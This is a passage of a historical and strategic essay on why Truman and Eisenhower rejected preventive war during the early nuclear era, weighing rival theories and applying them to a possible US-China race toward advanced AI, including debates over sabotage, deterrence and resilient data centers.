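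Schweller gave two reasons. First, citizens must fund a war with their taxes and risk their lives in it, and they are reluctant to do so when nobody has attacked them. A leader who fights anyway gets little credit, because nobody can prove that a worse war would otherwise have followed. Second, citizens of a democracy are likely to find it immoral to kill large numbers of people on a guess about the future, and their government must in the end respect their values.

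As Silverstone notes, the argument about costs applies to any war, so only the argument about values is specific to preventive ones. Schweller's historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Few great powers before the twentieth century were democracies, and it would not be surprising if, by chance, none of those few had started a preventive war.

Later events have weakened the claim further. Levy counts Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 as preventive. These attacks show that a democracy can strike for preventive reasons, although they do not strictly contradict a rule about great powers and wars, because each was a single raid by a small state. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 directly contradicts the rule if one accepts Silverstone's view that it was a preventive war. Congress had debated it openly, and 77 percent of the Senate and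 69 percent of the House voted to authorize force.

In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Silverstone argues that Americans of the 1940s and 1950s held the norm sincerely and across party lines, but that it had lost its influence by the early 1990s. He finds no moral resistance to the preventive option in the 1993–94 crisis over North Korea's nuclear program. He thinks a newer norm had displaced the old one and allowed force to keep nuclear weapons from "rogue states." His account fits Iraq better than Schweller's rule does. It also means that the behavior of democracies in general cannot show what restrained Truman.

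### Japanese cities and a Chinese bomb

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has made the main case against giving the norm much weight. In a 2007 article and in his collected essays, he argued that preventive thinking was common in American policy. The older view, as described in History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War*, was that Americans dismissed Cold War advocates of preventive war as "a crowd of loonies." Trachtenberg also once thought preventive motives were rare, but his research changed his mind. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) mostly admire the essays, but Betts thinks Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive war and preemption, and Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them look.

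The record of the 1950s supports Trachtenberg's claim that preventive war thinking was common, including among senior figures such as Symington, Radford and Eisenhower. Betts's complaint matters too, because much of what SAC planned was for use on warning of an attack, which is preemption rather than preventive war. And officials' interest in preventive war does not show that the norm against it was weak, since people can be tempted by something and still refuse it because they think it is wrong.

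The bombing of Japan is harder to reconcile with a strong moral restraint. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people in one night, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Officials who had accepted this could not easily claim that Americans did not kill civilians. Tierney notes how such a rule can erode, citing Dresden, where German civilians seemed like combatants because they were believed to be helping the war effort. But Japan had started that war, and a person could accept bombing cities in a war the enemy had begun and still think it wrong to begin one. The bombing of Japan therefore counts against explanations based on horror at the killing itself, such as Bernard Brodie's 1959 warning that preventive war meant the "unprovoked slaughter of millions," but it counts less against the explanation that Americans objected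 to starting a war unprovoked.

A later case comes closer to a fair test, because the target could not have hit back with nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied how to stop China from getting the bomb, including by attacking its nuclear plants. Many of them had heard the Pearl Harbor comparison in the White House months earlier. In June 1963 Kennedy said publicly that the United States "will never start a war," a promise Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor*. The next month Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about preventing a Chinese bomb, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested.

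President Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone, and China tested one in October. They were willing to consider bombing China's nuclear plants if fighting broke out for some other reason. This is consistent with objecting to starting a war but not to destroying the plants. But they also had practical reasons for caution. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance in Asia very much, and an attack could have set off a wider war there. The episode shows at least that a president could believe in the norm against starting a war, or say he did, and still have his staff study how to break it.

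### Did the norm change either president's decision?

A president could think starting a war was wrong but refuse for other reasons. Evidence that the norm made a difference would be a president who had a workable plan and good practical reasons to use it, but refused anyway. Failing that, it would help to find a president who changed his mind after hearing the moral argument, as Kennedy did. Tierney adds a simpler check, which is whether a leader made the same argument consistently in private and in public.

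Truman never had a workable plan for preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly. Silverstone concedes in his 2003 paper that America's moral limits weren't really tested before 1949, because the country had too few bombs and bombers. He also observes that Truman worked hard for international control of atomic energy and never ordered a crash program to make a preventive attack possible. But Truman wanted a small defense budget and expected the American lead to last for years, so he had reason not to order such a program even without moral objections.

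By 1952 the plan was much better, and Truman still refused. He made the moral case clearly in public, but it does not appear in his comments on Symington's memorandum or in his 1952 ultimatum notes. His horror at the atomic bombings in August 1945 was private and surely sincere, but it concerned how to fight a war that Japan had started.

*Preventive War and American Democracy* nonetheless holds that Truman rejected preventive war "on purely normative grounds." This goes further than the evidence. A norm that works well may leave few traces, since a president who finds an idea unacceptable has no reason to write out arguments against it. But a president who thought the war unwinnable would have left equally few, so their absence doesn't show why Truman refused.

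Eisenhower left much more evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Some months after the memorandum to Dulles, Churchill remarked to him that perhaps the West ought to act before the Russians had as many bombs as the Americans. According to Churchill, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered." In June 1954 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should prepare now to fight the Soviet Union. He added that he had raised the question at earlier meetings, never facetiously. Seven weeks later he dismissed the idea at his press conference.

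Eisenhower's recorded reasons for giving up the idea of preventive war were mostly practical, though he may also have thought it wrong even as he kept returning to it. Silverstone lists three. Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans. Nobody knew what to do with the world after winning such a war. And the Constitution required Congress to vote on a declaration of war, which it could not debate and pass in secret, so a lawful attack could not be a surprise. Dulles thought the killing would be wrong, but no record shows that his argument changed Eisenhower's mind the way Ball's changed Kennedy's.

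## Which explanation of the refusal fits the record best?

Truman and Eisenhower refused preventive war throughout the decade, but interest in it rose and fell. An explanation has to fit both facts. A belief that starting wars is wrong, for instance, could help explain the steady refusal, but not why American officials talked about preventive war so much more in 1950 than in 1946.

Scholars disagree partly because they have studied different years. George Quester concentrates on the American nuclear monopoly and finds no serious interest in preventive war before 1949. Trachtenberg's article on the American lead as a "wasting asset" covers 1949 to 1954, and he finds a lot of interest. Both could be right about the years they studied. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), one of the first full surveys, covers 1945 to 1955. The government removed the author's name from the released copy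 of the 2008 study for the Office of Net Assessment, but Quester almost certainly wrote it, because its chapter titles match those of his *Preemption, prevention and proliferation* (2009).

### What each explanation predicts

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a state might be tempted to strike while its rival was still building a bomb, but that even a rudimentary arsenal would remove the temptation. Scott Sagan sets out and disputes this argument in *More Will Be Worse*. If Waltz was right, American interest in preventive war should have been highest during the nuclear monopoly and disappeared soon after August 1949.

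An explanation based on American weakness predicts nearly the reverse. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state with strong conventional forces can pursue a bomb more safely, because an attacker would suffer unacceptable losses. On this view, the Soviet army protected the Soviet bomb program, and American interest in preventive war should have grown only as the United States became able to win with acceptable losses.

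Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, considers both the current balance of power and how it is expected to change. He argues that a leading state expecting a moderate decline will take risks short of war, and that it will start a major war only if it expects a steep decline and sees no other way to stop it. Interest in preventive war should therefore rise and fall with the government's forecasts of decline. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, also argues that a closing "window" can tempt a state to attack, but he adds that it can lead a government to rush diplomacy or to conclude that agreements are worthless. His three test cases are Nazi Germany, Japan in 1940 and 1941, and the United States from 1950 to 1954.

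The table turns these arguments, and two others discussed below, into rough predictions about how much interest there should have been.

| Explanation | 1946 | 1949 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States was too weak to win | Low | Low | Low | High |
| It feared Soviet retaliation (Waltz) | High | High until August, then falling | Low | Low |
| Interest followed the expected decline (Copeland) | Low | Rising after August | High | High, unless officials expected a stalemate |
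| It was arming for a showdown (Trachtenberg) | No prediction | Low | Low until the new weapons arrived | High, then fading |
| Officers favored war more than civilians did (Sagan) | Steady among officers | Steady among officers | Steady among officers | Steady among officers |
| What happened | Low | Low | High | High, then formally ruled out |

"Interest" is hard to measure. *Rethinking the Bomb*, a 2019 article on American strategy, separates the history of nuclear policy into what intellectuals wrote, what officials said in public, what the armed forces planned and what presidents decided. Interest can rise in one of these while it falls in another. After Truman's broadcast in September 1950, officials said much less about preventive war in public, but four months later Symington secretly proposed his showdown.

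### Why so little interest in 1946 and 1949?

In 1946 the United States had nine bombs and was trying to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, yet hardly anyone in office wanted to attack it, which is a serious problem for Waltz's argument.

Military weakness fits the record better, but Quester doubts that it fully explains the refusal. He asks why Truman didn't spend more on making bombs if they were scarce. If Western armies were small because the monopoly made up for them, the government had more reason to preserve the monopoly. Officials could not have been sure that bombing would fail, since Japan had surrendered after two atomic bombs. Quester also points out that a forecast that the Soviets would need ten years to build a bomb should not have ended the discussion, because governments have worried about Iran's program despite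 similar estimates.

These objections don't show that Truman considered a war and decided against it, because he may have expected the American lead to last. His later conduct is better evidence. He built up the arsenal and still refused to attack, so a shortage of bombs cannot have been his only reason.

In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) suggests another reason for the lack of interest. He argues that at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes in effect accepted Soviet control of the countries the Soviet army occupied, while keeping the Soviets out of the rest of Europe. A government that was willing to accept this division had little to gain from a war.

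Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, told the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. A month later, according to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs wrote that if there was too little warning to mobilize industry, the United States would need to recognize early that war was "practically at hand," because early entry would bring important military advantages. That argument is closer to preemption than to preventive war, since its premise was that war was coming soon.

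Waltz's explanation predicts that the incentive to attack would begin to disappear after the Soviet test of August 1949, while Copeland's predicts that it would grow. For several months neither change was clear. The government began to arm and ordered the review that became NSC-68. In April 1950 NSC-68 answered the case for preventive war, which suggests that people were making it. This fits Copeland's explanation better than Waltz's. Copeland would also expect the government to try an arms build-up first, as it did.

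### What changed in 1950?

The nuclear balance hardly changed between April and August 1950. In April the argument about preventive war was mostly private, but in August, after the North Korean invasion, Matthews made it in public.

No explanation based only on weapons can account for the outburst of interest in preventive war in the summer of 1950. If weakness explained the refusal, interest should have been low that summer, when SAC was unprepared and the American army was losing in Korea. It should also have been low if the explanation were fear of retaliation. Copeland's theory does better, because NSC-68 had forecast a dangerous decline by 1954, but that forecast came before the outburst. Levy's point about intentions helps explain the timing, because the invasion of South Korea gave Americans more reason to fear what Soviet leaders would do with a larger arsenal.

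Weakness gave the government good reason to refuse a preventive war in 1950, but it can't explain why more people wanted one.

### Was the build-up meant for a showdown?

Trachtenberg reads NSC-68 as a plan to push the Soviet Union back once the United States was strong enough. The paper called for "calculated and gradual coercion" and aimed to check and roll back the Soviet drive for world domination. Its drafters wanted a lead so large that the Soviets would retreat without fighting. On this reading, they rejected war in 1950 partly because it was too early to apply pressure.

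The wording of NSC-68 gives him some support. When it refused to threaten the Soviet Union, it referred to "our present atomic superiority," which left open what a government with a greater superiority might do. Nitze's later complaints also support him. In January 1953 Nitze told Acheson that the United States was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog," unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone beyond its immediate position. If Nitze had wanted only to deter an attack, he would have had little reason to complain. In September 1954, after leaving office, he was still writing about taking greater risks of general war to get a settlement with Moscow.

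But coercion does not necessarily mean planning for a showdown. NSC-68 set no ultimatum and no date for making one, and it aimed to make the Soviets give way gradually. It accepted more risk of war than Kennan or Bohlen did, which puts it closer to a showdown than the usual description of it as a defensive paper suggests, but it did not advocate preventive war.

The timing also explains why the policy was never really tried. The rearmament decisions came in late 1950 and took two years to transform the military balance, by which time the Truman administration was about to leave office. Trachtenberg thinks that Acheson, whom General Bradley called an "uncompromising hawk," might have used the new strength if he had had it sooner. That is a guess, and Truman would have had to approve. When Symington asked for a political showdown in January 1951, Truman turned him down. The United States was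 still militarily weak, so the refusal doesn't show what Truman would have done with the arsenal of 1953, but his comments in the margin do not suggest that he was waiting for a better moment.

### Why did the interest end in a refusal in 1954?

If Trachtenberg is right, interest should have grown as the new weapons arrived and faded as the Soviets caught up. The record for 1953 and 1954 fits this fairly well. The Doolittle committee's proposed deadline, Eisenhower's questions about war and Radford's warning to the council all came in those two years. Trachtenberg writes that by the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

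By 1954, weakness explains the refusal much less well. Fear of retaliation explains it well, and Eisenhower publicly gave that as his reason. Waltz was therefore right that a state with a small arsenal could deter one with a much larger arsenal, but he dated the change too early. Americans still discussed an attack in 1950, when the Soviet Union had five bombs, but by 1954 the prospect of losing several cities weighed heavily on Eisenhower.

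Copeland's explanation depends on how far officials expected the United States to decline. Radford forecast a showdown, which corresponds to case (a) in the two-period model. NSC 5440 forecast mutual deterrence, which corresponds to case (b), and the government adopted that forecast. The Soviet arsenal grew in both forecasts, but fighting looked better than waiting only in Radford's.

Van Evera argues that governments often exaggerate how large these windows are, and the American case partly supports him. NSC-68 put the critical date in 1954, but officials who studied a surprise attack in 1961 still thought it might destroy nearly all Soviet intercontinental missiles. *Rethinking the Bomb* describes an American search for nuclear superiority that continued even after Washington had accepted equal numbers in the 1970s. An arms race was an alternative to war, and it remained available for longer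 than the advocates of early action had expected. Still, the officials of 1961 also thought that retaliation could kill millions of Americans, so the United States had lost the chance to fight without risking heavy casualties well before it lost its lead.

None of these theories explains why Eisenhower asked about preparing for war in June 1954 and dismissed the idea seven weeks later, since the balance of power had not changed in between. Jervis's doubts about leaders' consistency are a good reason not to demand that one theory fit every remark.

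### Did officers want war more than civilians did?

Sagan argues that military officers are more attracted to preventive war than civilian leaders are. Waltz replied that officers are no keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan accepts that this may be true of military interventions in general, but gives five reasons why preventive war is different.

The military profession attracts and trains people who readily accept that it is better to fight a war now than later. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, so they give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and domestic damage that winning could do. They prefer to attack because an attacker can follow its own plan and make the enemy react. They plan for the immediate war and neglect the problems that would follow it, which they regard as the politicians' job.

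Much of this fits General Anderson and LeMay. Anderson offered a one-week campaign but showed no apparent interest in what the United States would do afterward. But Sagan's explanation is better at predicting who would favor war than when they would favor it, because officers' training did not change between April and August 1950.

This explanation also has awkward exceptions. Matthews and Symington were civilians, though each had run a military department and may have absorbed some of its outlook. The officers on the Harmon committee gave the government some of its best reasons for doubting that an attack would work, and an Air Force general, Vandenberg, dismissed Anderson. *First Operational Requirement for Deterrence*, a summary of Sagan's American evidence, lists the Joint Chiefs' support for first-strike doctrines under Truman. That support is weak evidence that they preferred preventive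 war, because a first strike can also be preemptive.

Eisenhower had been an officer for most of his life, but he worried about what would follow a victory, which Sagan expects officers to neglect. Sagan's last reason may explain this, since as president Eisenhower was responsible for the postwar world. If so, a person's current office mattered more than his military background. Sagan regards the United States as a hard test for his theory because its civilian control of the military was strong, and he expects the danger of preventive war to be greater in countries where officers make the decision themselves.

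### Did officials think time was on their side?

People who looked at the same Soviet arsenal came to different conclusions about war, and their disagreement often began with whether time favored the West. Kennan made the best-known argument that it did in a July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X." He compared Soviet policy to a stream that fills every space open to it. On this view, the Soviets had no deadline for expanding, and the West could block them without attacking the Soviet Union. Kennan expected the Soviet Union to break up or grow milder if it was contained for long enough.

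This belief matches the positions people took. Truman and Dulles were fairly hopeful about the contest with Moscow and opposed a showdown, while Symington and Project Solarium's Task Force C thought the West was losing ground and wanted to take greater risks.

The belief could have been an effect of the refusal instead of a cause. A president who finds war unacceptable has a strong reason to hope that he won't need one. Trachtenberg points out that the policy of holding a line in Europe was in place before Kennan named it, so Kennan's article cannot have been the original cause. Some of the optimism was also doubtful. Stephen Schuker, one of Trachtenberg's reviewers in the 2012 roundtable with Jervis and colleagues, agrees with him that the Soviet Union used even its small arsenal of 1949 to 1953 to gain influence, which Kennan had not expected.

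NSC-68 is the best test. It was pessimistic about existing policy and still rejected preventive war, so a refusal did not require confidence about the future. But it expected rearmament to help, and someone who shared its pessimism without that expectation would have found war much harder to reject.

Expectations about the future are therefore the best single explanation of who was interested in preventive war and when, but they explain the refusal less completely. In 1946 few officials saw any urgency, in 1950 the United States could not count on winning, and by 1954 it could not count on escaping damage. No American president in this period faced a war that looked both necessary and winnable with few losses.

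### Was the refusal safe?

A dangerous decision can turn out well, so the absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the advocates were wrong and the presidents were right. Trachtenberg writes that, given how well things worked out, very few people today would regret that the United States never carried out the strategy in NSC-68. That is surely how people feel, but their view rests on the outcome. Sagan compares the superpowers' Cold War experience to "walking across thin ice," and warns against assuming that anyone could safely do it again.

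If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 percent in each year from 1955 until the Soviet collapse in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had a 48 percent chance of avoiding one for all 36 years. At 1 percent a year, that chance would have been 70 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only modest evidence that waiting was fairly safe. Someone who initially thought an annual risk of 2 percent was as likely as one of 0.1 percent should, after those 36 years, still give the higher figure about a one-in-three chance of being right.

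War also seemed possible several times. Richard Betts, another reviewer in the roundtable, counts three crises over West Berlin in the first fifteen years of the Cold War, and the Cuban missile crisis followed soon after. Radford's forecast of a showdown by about 1960 was not foolish, although the crises ended without the war he feared.

Quester notes that opinion could still change. If nobody uses a nuclear weapon before 2045, he expects people to celebrate a century of restraint and to think a preventive war would have been criminally unnecessary. If nuclear weapons destroy cities before then, the case for having acted in the 1940s will look much stronger, though what Truman knew in 1948 would be the same in either case.

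Judging the decision fairly means comparing the risk of waiting with what an early war would probably have done. Suppose that a later war would have killed five times as many people as an early one, and that the chance of a later war was 30 percent, about what a 1 percent annual risk adds up to over 36 years. Waiting would then have killed, on average, one and a half times as many people as fighting early, provided that the early war ended the danger for good. It is very doubtful that it would have, because the Soviets could have rebuilt, and Waltz thought that bombing a country repeatedly or occupying it to prevent this would be "forbiddingly difficult." If an early war had left an even chance of the same danger returning, fighting early would have killed more people on average than waiting.

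## What carries over to a state whose AI lead is expected to erode?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the American nuclear monopoly as a case of a country that may have held a decisive advantage over all others and did not use it to take control. He was asking what the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might do. Later writers have worried more about what other states would do to stop that state.

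In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an advantage nobody could overcome. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this view against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect capable states to threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems about to endanger their survival, and they call the standoff mutually assured AI malfunction. They also call the sabotage preemptive, but much of it would be preventive, because the rival would be building a system, not preparing an attack. General Anderson also blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention in 1947.

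Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less alarmed. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, their RAND working paper, concludes that the probability of a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is low in absolute terms. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND report on the same subject that says the risk depends on four things: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes coercion as well as war, so the list is close to the quantities in the two-period model. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and permanently.

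Clark points out that telling officials how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. NSC-68 had a similar problem, since the evidence meant to frighten Washington into rearming was also the best evidence for a preventive war.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that would lead a government to race for superintelligence would also give a rival that shared them good reason to fight before it lost the race. Those beliefs are that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

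### How large is the American lead?

In December 2026 the strongest public AI models were American. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. That lead is shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly and much harder to measure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Bomb counts had errors too, but everyone agreed on the unit. The measured gap between two AI models depends on the test. Two models that score 95 and 96 percent on an easy test look equal, though one may be far better at harder work. Laboratories also keep some models private, so a comparison of public models can miss the best system on either side.

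Even a perfect comparison of models would leave out how many copies each country can run. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times the computing power, that country can put ten times as many copies to work on weapons design or on building the next model. A government could therefore have a model as good as its rival's and still be far behind in how much work its copies can do.

American analysts in 1949 missed the date of the Soviet bomb by almost four years, even though they were estimating the output of mines and factories. An error a tenth as large would be about five months, which could be most of the present AI lead, so a government that thought it was ahead might already be behind. Rendall and colleagues worry about such errors because two countries that judge the balance of power differently could go to war, each expecting to win.

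### Is an AI lead a weapon?

The atomic bomb was itself a weapon, which the United States could drop on a city in August 1945, but a better AI model has no effect on an enemy until someone uses it to build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or strengthen an economy.

The contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about much else, but two of them stress this delay. James Fearon, whose 1995 article is the basis of the two-period model, points out that even if an AI had brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories, settle many small decisions and train an army to use the drones. Karl Mueller of RAND likewise assumed that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI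 after it arrived. The United States had a similar lead that it could not yet use in 1947, when Strategic Air Command had bombers but no bombs.

Cyberattack is the main exception, since an AI system that finds weaknesses in software needs no factory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists devastating cyberattacks, foreign influence operations and new weapons among the things that sole possession of very powerful AI might allow, but calls these capabilities speculative.

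The comparison with 1950 is also weakened because the atomic bomb was both the advantage the United States was losing and its means of attacking the country that was catching up. If the United States lost its AI lead, it would still have its missiles, and it could hit a Chinese data center next year about as easily as this year, unless Chinese AI had greatly improved China's defenses by then. The leader is therefore under less pressure to attack before a particular date. But China also has missiles and could attack American data centers now, whereas the Soviet Union could do nothing in 1946 to stop American bomb production.

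### Would anyone see the lead end?

The first Soviet test ended the US nuclear monopoly on a single day, and American officials knew about it within weeks. An AI lead could end without any such event, because a laboratory might overtake its rivals with a model it never releases. The state that had been ahead might not find out for months.

China can probably see American progress fairly well. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that China will likely follow American work closely and that American projects are probably not secure enough to prevent it. But it also says that China might see the evidence and not believe it, because influential people there seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. CIA analysts made a similar mistake in 1947, when they trusted old uranium surveys over the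 report from Bitterfeld.

Being able to see the change could make an attack more likely. By the time anyone detected the Soviet test, it was too late to prevent a Soviet bomb. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, might become visible while there was still time to interrupt it. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war at that moment. A slow, ambiguous change would give a government no obvious day to act, but more time to imagine the worst. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that this long uncertain period is the main danger, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Both could be right, because Kreps is concerned with a war begun by mistake and Brundage with accidents or misuse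 that careful work would have prevented.

### How fast would it spread?

The Soviet Union had a spy inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four years to build a bomb, because it had to produce its own plutonium. By contrast, someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable computers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives that model to everyone. A laboratory can also train its own model on a better model's answers.

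A state leading in AI that bombed its rival's computers might destroy very little of what the rival knew. When General Anderson offered to destroy the Soviet "A-bomb nests," TIME objected that the bombs already made would survive. A copied model is easier to hide than a bomb. But chips are harder to copy, and a rival that stole a model would still need enough of them to run it widely and train its successor.

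Fast copying also gives the trailing state a reason to be patient. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy what they can and try to put it to better use. A government following that plan would want American laboratories to keep working, so it would spy on them rather than attack them. Stalin followed something like this plan from 1945 to 1949, although he had no way to attack American atomic plants.

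### What would an attack hit?

American planners in 1949 knew too little about the Soviet atomic plants to target them. Large data centers are easier to find because of their size and power use, but they are only one part of an AI program. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build or pay for them. An attacker could use missiles, sabotage, cyberattacks, assassination or threats.

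That range matters because the advocates of 1950 were choosing between general war and waiting. A government worried about AI could try something much smaller. It might corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and hope the other side blamed a fault in its own software. Mueller points out that a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He adds that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

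The most likely preventive attack over AI may therefore fall short of war, but it can still start one. If the attack failed, the attacker would have to decide whether to try something larger, and if the victim discovered it, the victim would have to decide how to respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that threats of sabotage would produce the stability that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for.

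### What difference do two nuclear arsenals make?

Symington and Anderson wanted to confront the Soviet Union while it had only a handful of atomic bombs. The United States and China can each hit the other's cities with nuclear weapons, so Eisenhower's 1954 objection that a preventive war would leave several American cities in ruins applies to a war over AI from the start.

The objection would fail if AI could make nuclear weapons useless. Some writers fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that nothing gets through. Fearon thinks neither is likely. To disarm a well-prepared country, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden bomb at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and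 disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, as traffickers do with drugs.

The strongest part of this argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, however clever the planner is. Better AI could improve the simulations, but a president would still have to trust a simulation with millions of lives. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of the other side's leaders and officers. He does not expect that, and says that if it happened, nuclear weapons would be far from the worst problem.

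Fearon also has an answer to the fear of being coerced, which drove much of the case for war in 1950. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon writes that a conflict among nuclear powers is less like a wrestling match than an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more nuclear risk. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI could therefore go on refusing demands that threatened its survival. In the model this is case (b), where waiting is better than fighting. Kennan made a similar judgment about the Soviet bomb in February 1950. Nitze's staff disagreed with him, for reasons similar to those of people who think AGI will let its owner dictate terms.

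Governments might not believe Fearon. Mueller stresses that a state decides based on what its leaders expect AI to do, and that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were not feasible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects the other is about to strike. AI could make such a crisis worse by shortening the time for decisions. The same danger of preemption grew in the later 1950s, and it can arise even if no one wants a preventive war.

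### Which side would strike first?

The Americans who argued for war in 1950 wanted the United States to strike before the Soviet Union caught up. Most writing on AI is about the opposite risk, that the state behind might strike before the leader gets too far ahead to stop. Both motives are preventive, but they call for different remedies.

The laggard expects the leader's power to rise, so the leader is the state that cannot commit itself to future restraint. Patell and Guest explain why an American promise not to threaten China's survival would be hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today, such as lost reputation or money, might look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. The people in charge could also change, or could come to want more once they could get it. An aggressive government could make any promise and break it once it had the advantage.

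But they think the problem is easier if the laggard is unsure. Chinese leaders might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, that Washington would use it to destroy them, or that the advantage would last. An American promise would then only have to lower their fear enough to make war look worse than waiting, even if they didn't fully believe it. Suppose they would attack if they thought there was more than a 20 percent chance of being destroyed later. If they put the chance of a decisive American advantage at 40 percent, and the chance that Washington would use it to destroy them at 60 percent, the risk is 24 percent and they attack. If the promise persuades them to lower the 60 percent to 45 percent, the risk falls to 18 percent and they wait.

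Unlike most of this writing, Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A probable reason is that many leaders will doubt that AGI matters before it exists. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that already had AGI would know what it could do and have more reason to fear a second owner. If so, the American position of 1945 to 1949 may be a better guide to the greater danger than the recent focus on the laggard suggests. Both dangers may still be small in absolute terms.

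The laggard also has a practical problem because the leader can hit back. Suppose the leader is 12 months from AGI and the laggard is 20 months away, and that each attack delays its target by a known amount.

| What happens | Leader arrives in | Laggard arrives in | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 12 months | 20 months | Leader, by 8 |
| Laggard attacks and costs the leader 12 months | 24 months | 20 months | Laggard, by 4 |
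| Leader answers and costs the laggard 12 months | 24 months | 32 months | Leader, by 8 |
| Leader answers but costs the laggard only 3 months | 24 months | 23 months | Laggard, by 1 |
| Laggard attacks dispersed sites and costs the leader 4 months | 16 months | 20 months | Leader, by 4 |

An even exchange of attacks sets both states back a year and leaves the leader just as far ahead. The laggard gains only if it does more damage than it suffers. Mueller notes that a losing state might gladly accept that trade, as a chess player gives up a rook for a queen, so a threat to respond in kind may not deter it. The last row shows the value of making the attack less effective.

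### Build-up, allies and agreed limits

NSC-68 recommended building up American strength instead of fighting. The closest AI counterpart is a faster race. According to Rendall and colleagues, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI in 2024. Bohlen considered this kind of build-up in 1951, and doubted the claim that Western rearmament might push Moscow into a preventive war. The claim looks more plausible for AI, because a rival that expects to be permanently shut out has less reason to wait than one that expects to keep building bombs.

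A different kind of build-up would make the leader harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary develops. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. The RAND report that Clark quotes suggests dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that no single site is essential. Wohlstetter wanted similar protection for SAC's bombers.

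Resilience is attractive mainly because it does not threaten anyone directly, but it is expensive, and an attacker can look for the part that remains exposed. It also addresses only one of the two motives for an attack. If American data centers were invulnerable, China would have less hope of stopping them but might become more afraid of what they would produce. Mueller also reports the opposite proposal, that the United States should deliberately leave some of its AI infrastructure open to attack as a reassurance. Both proposals have some merit, but a government cannot fully adopt both.

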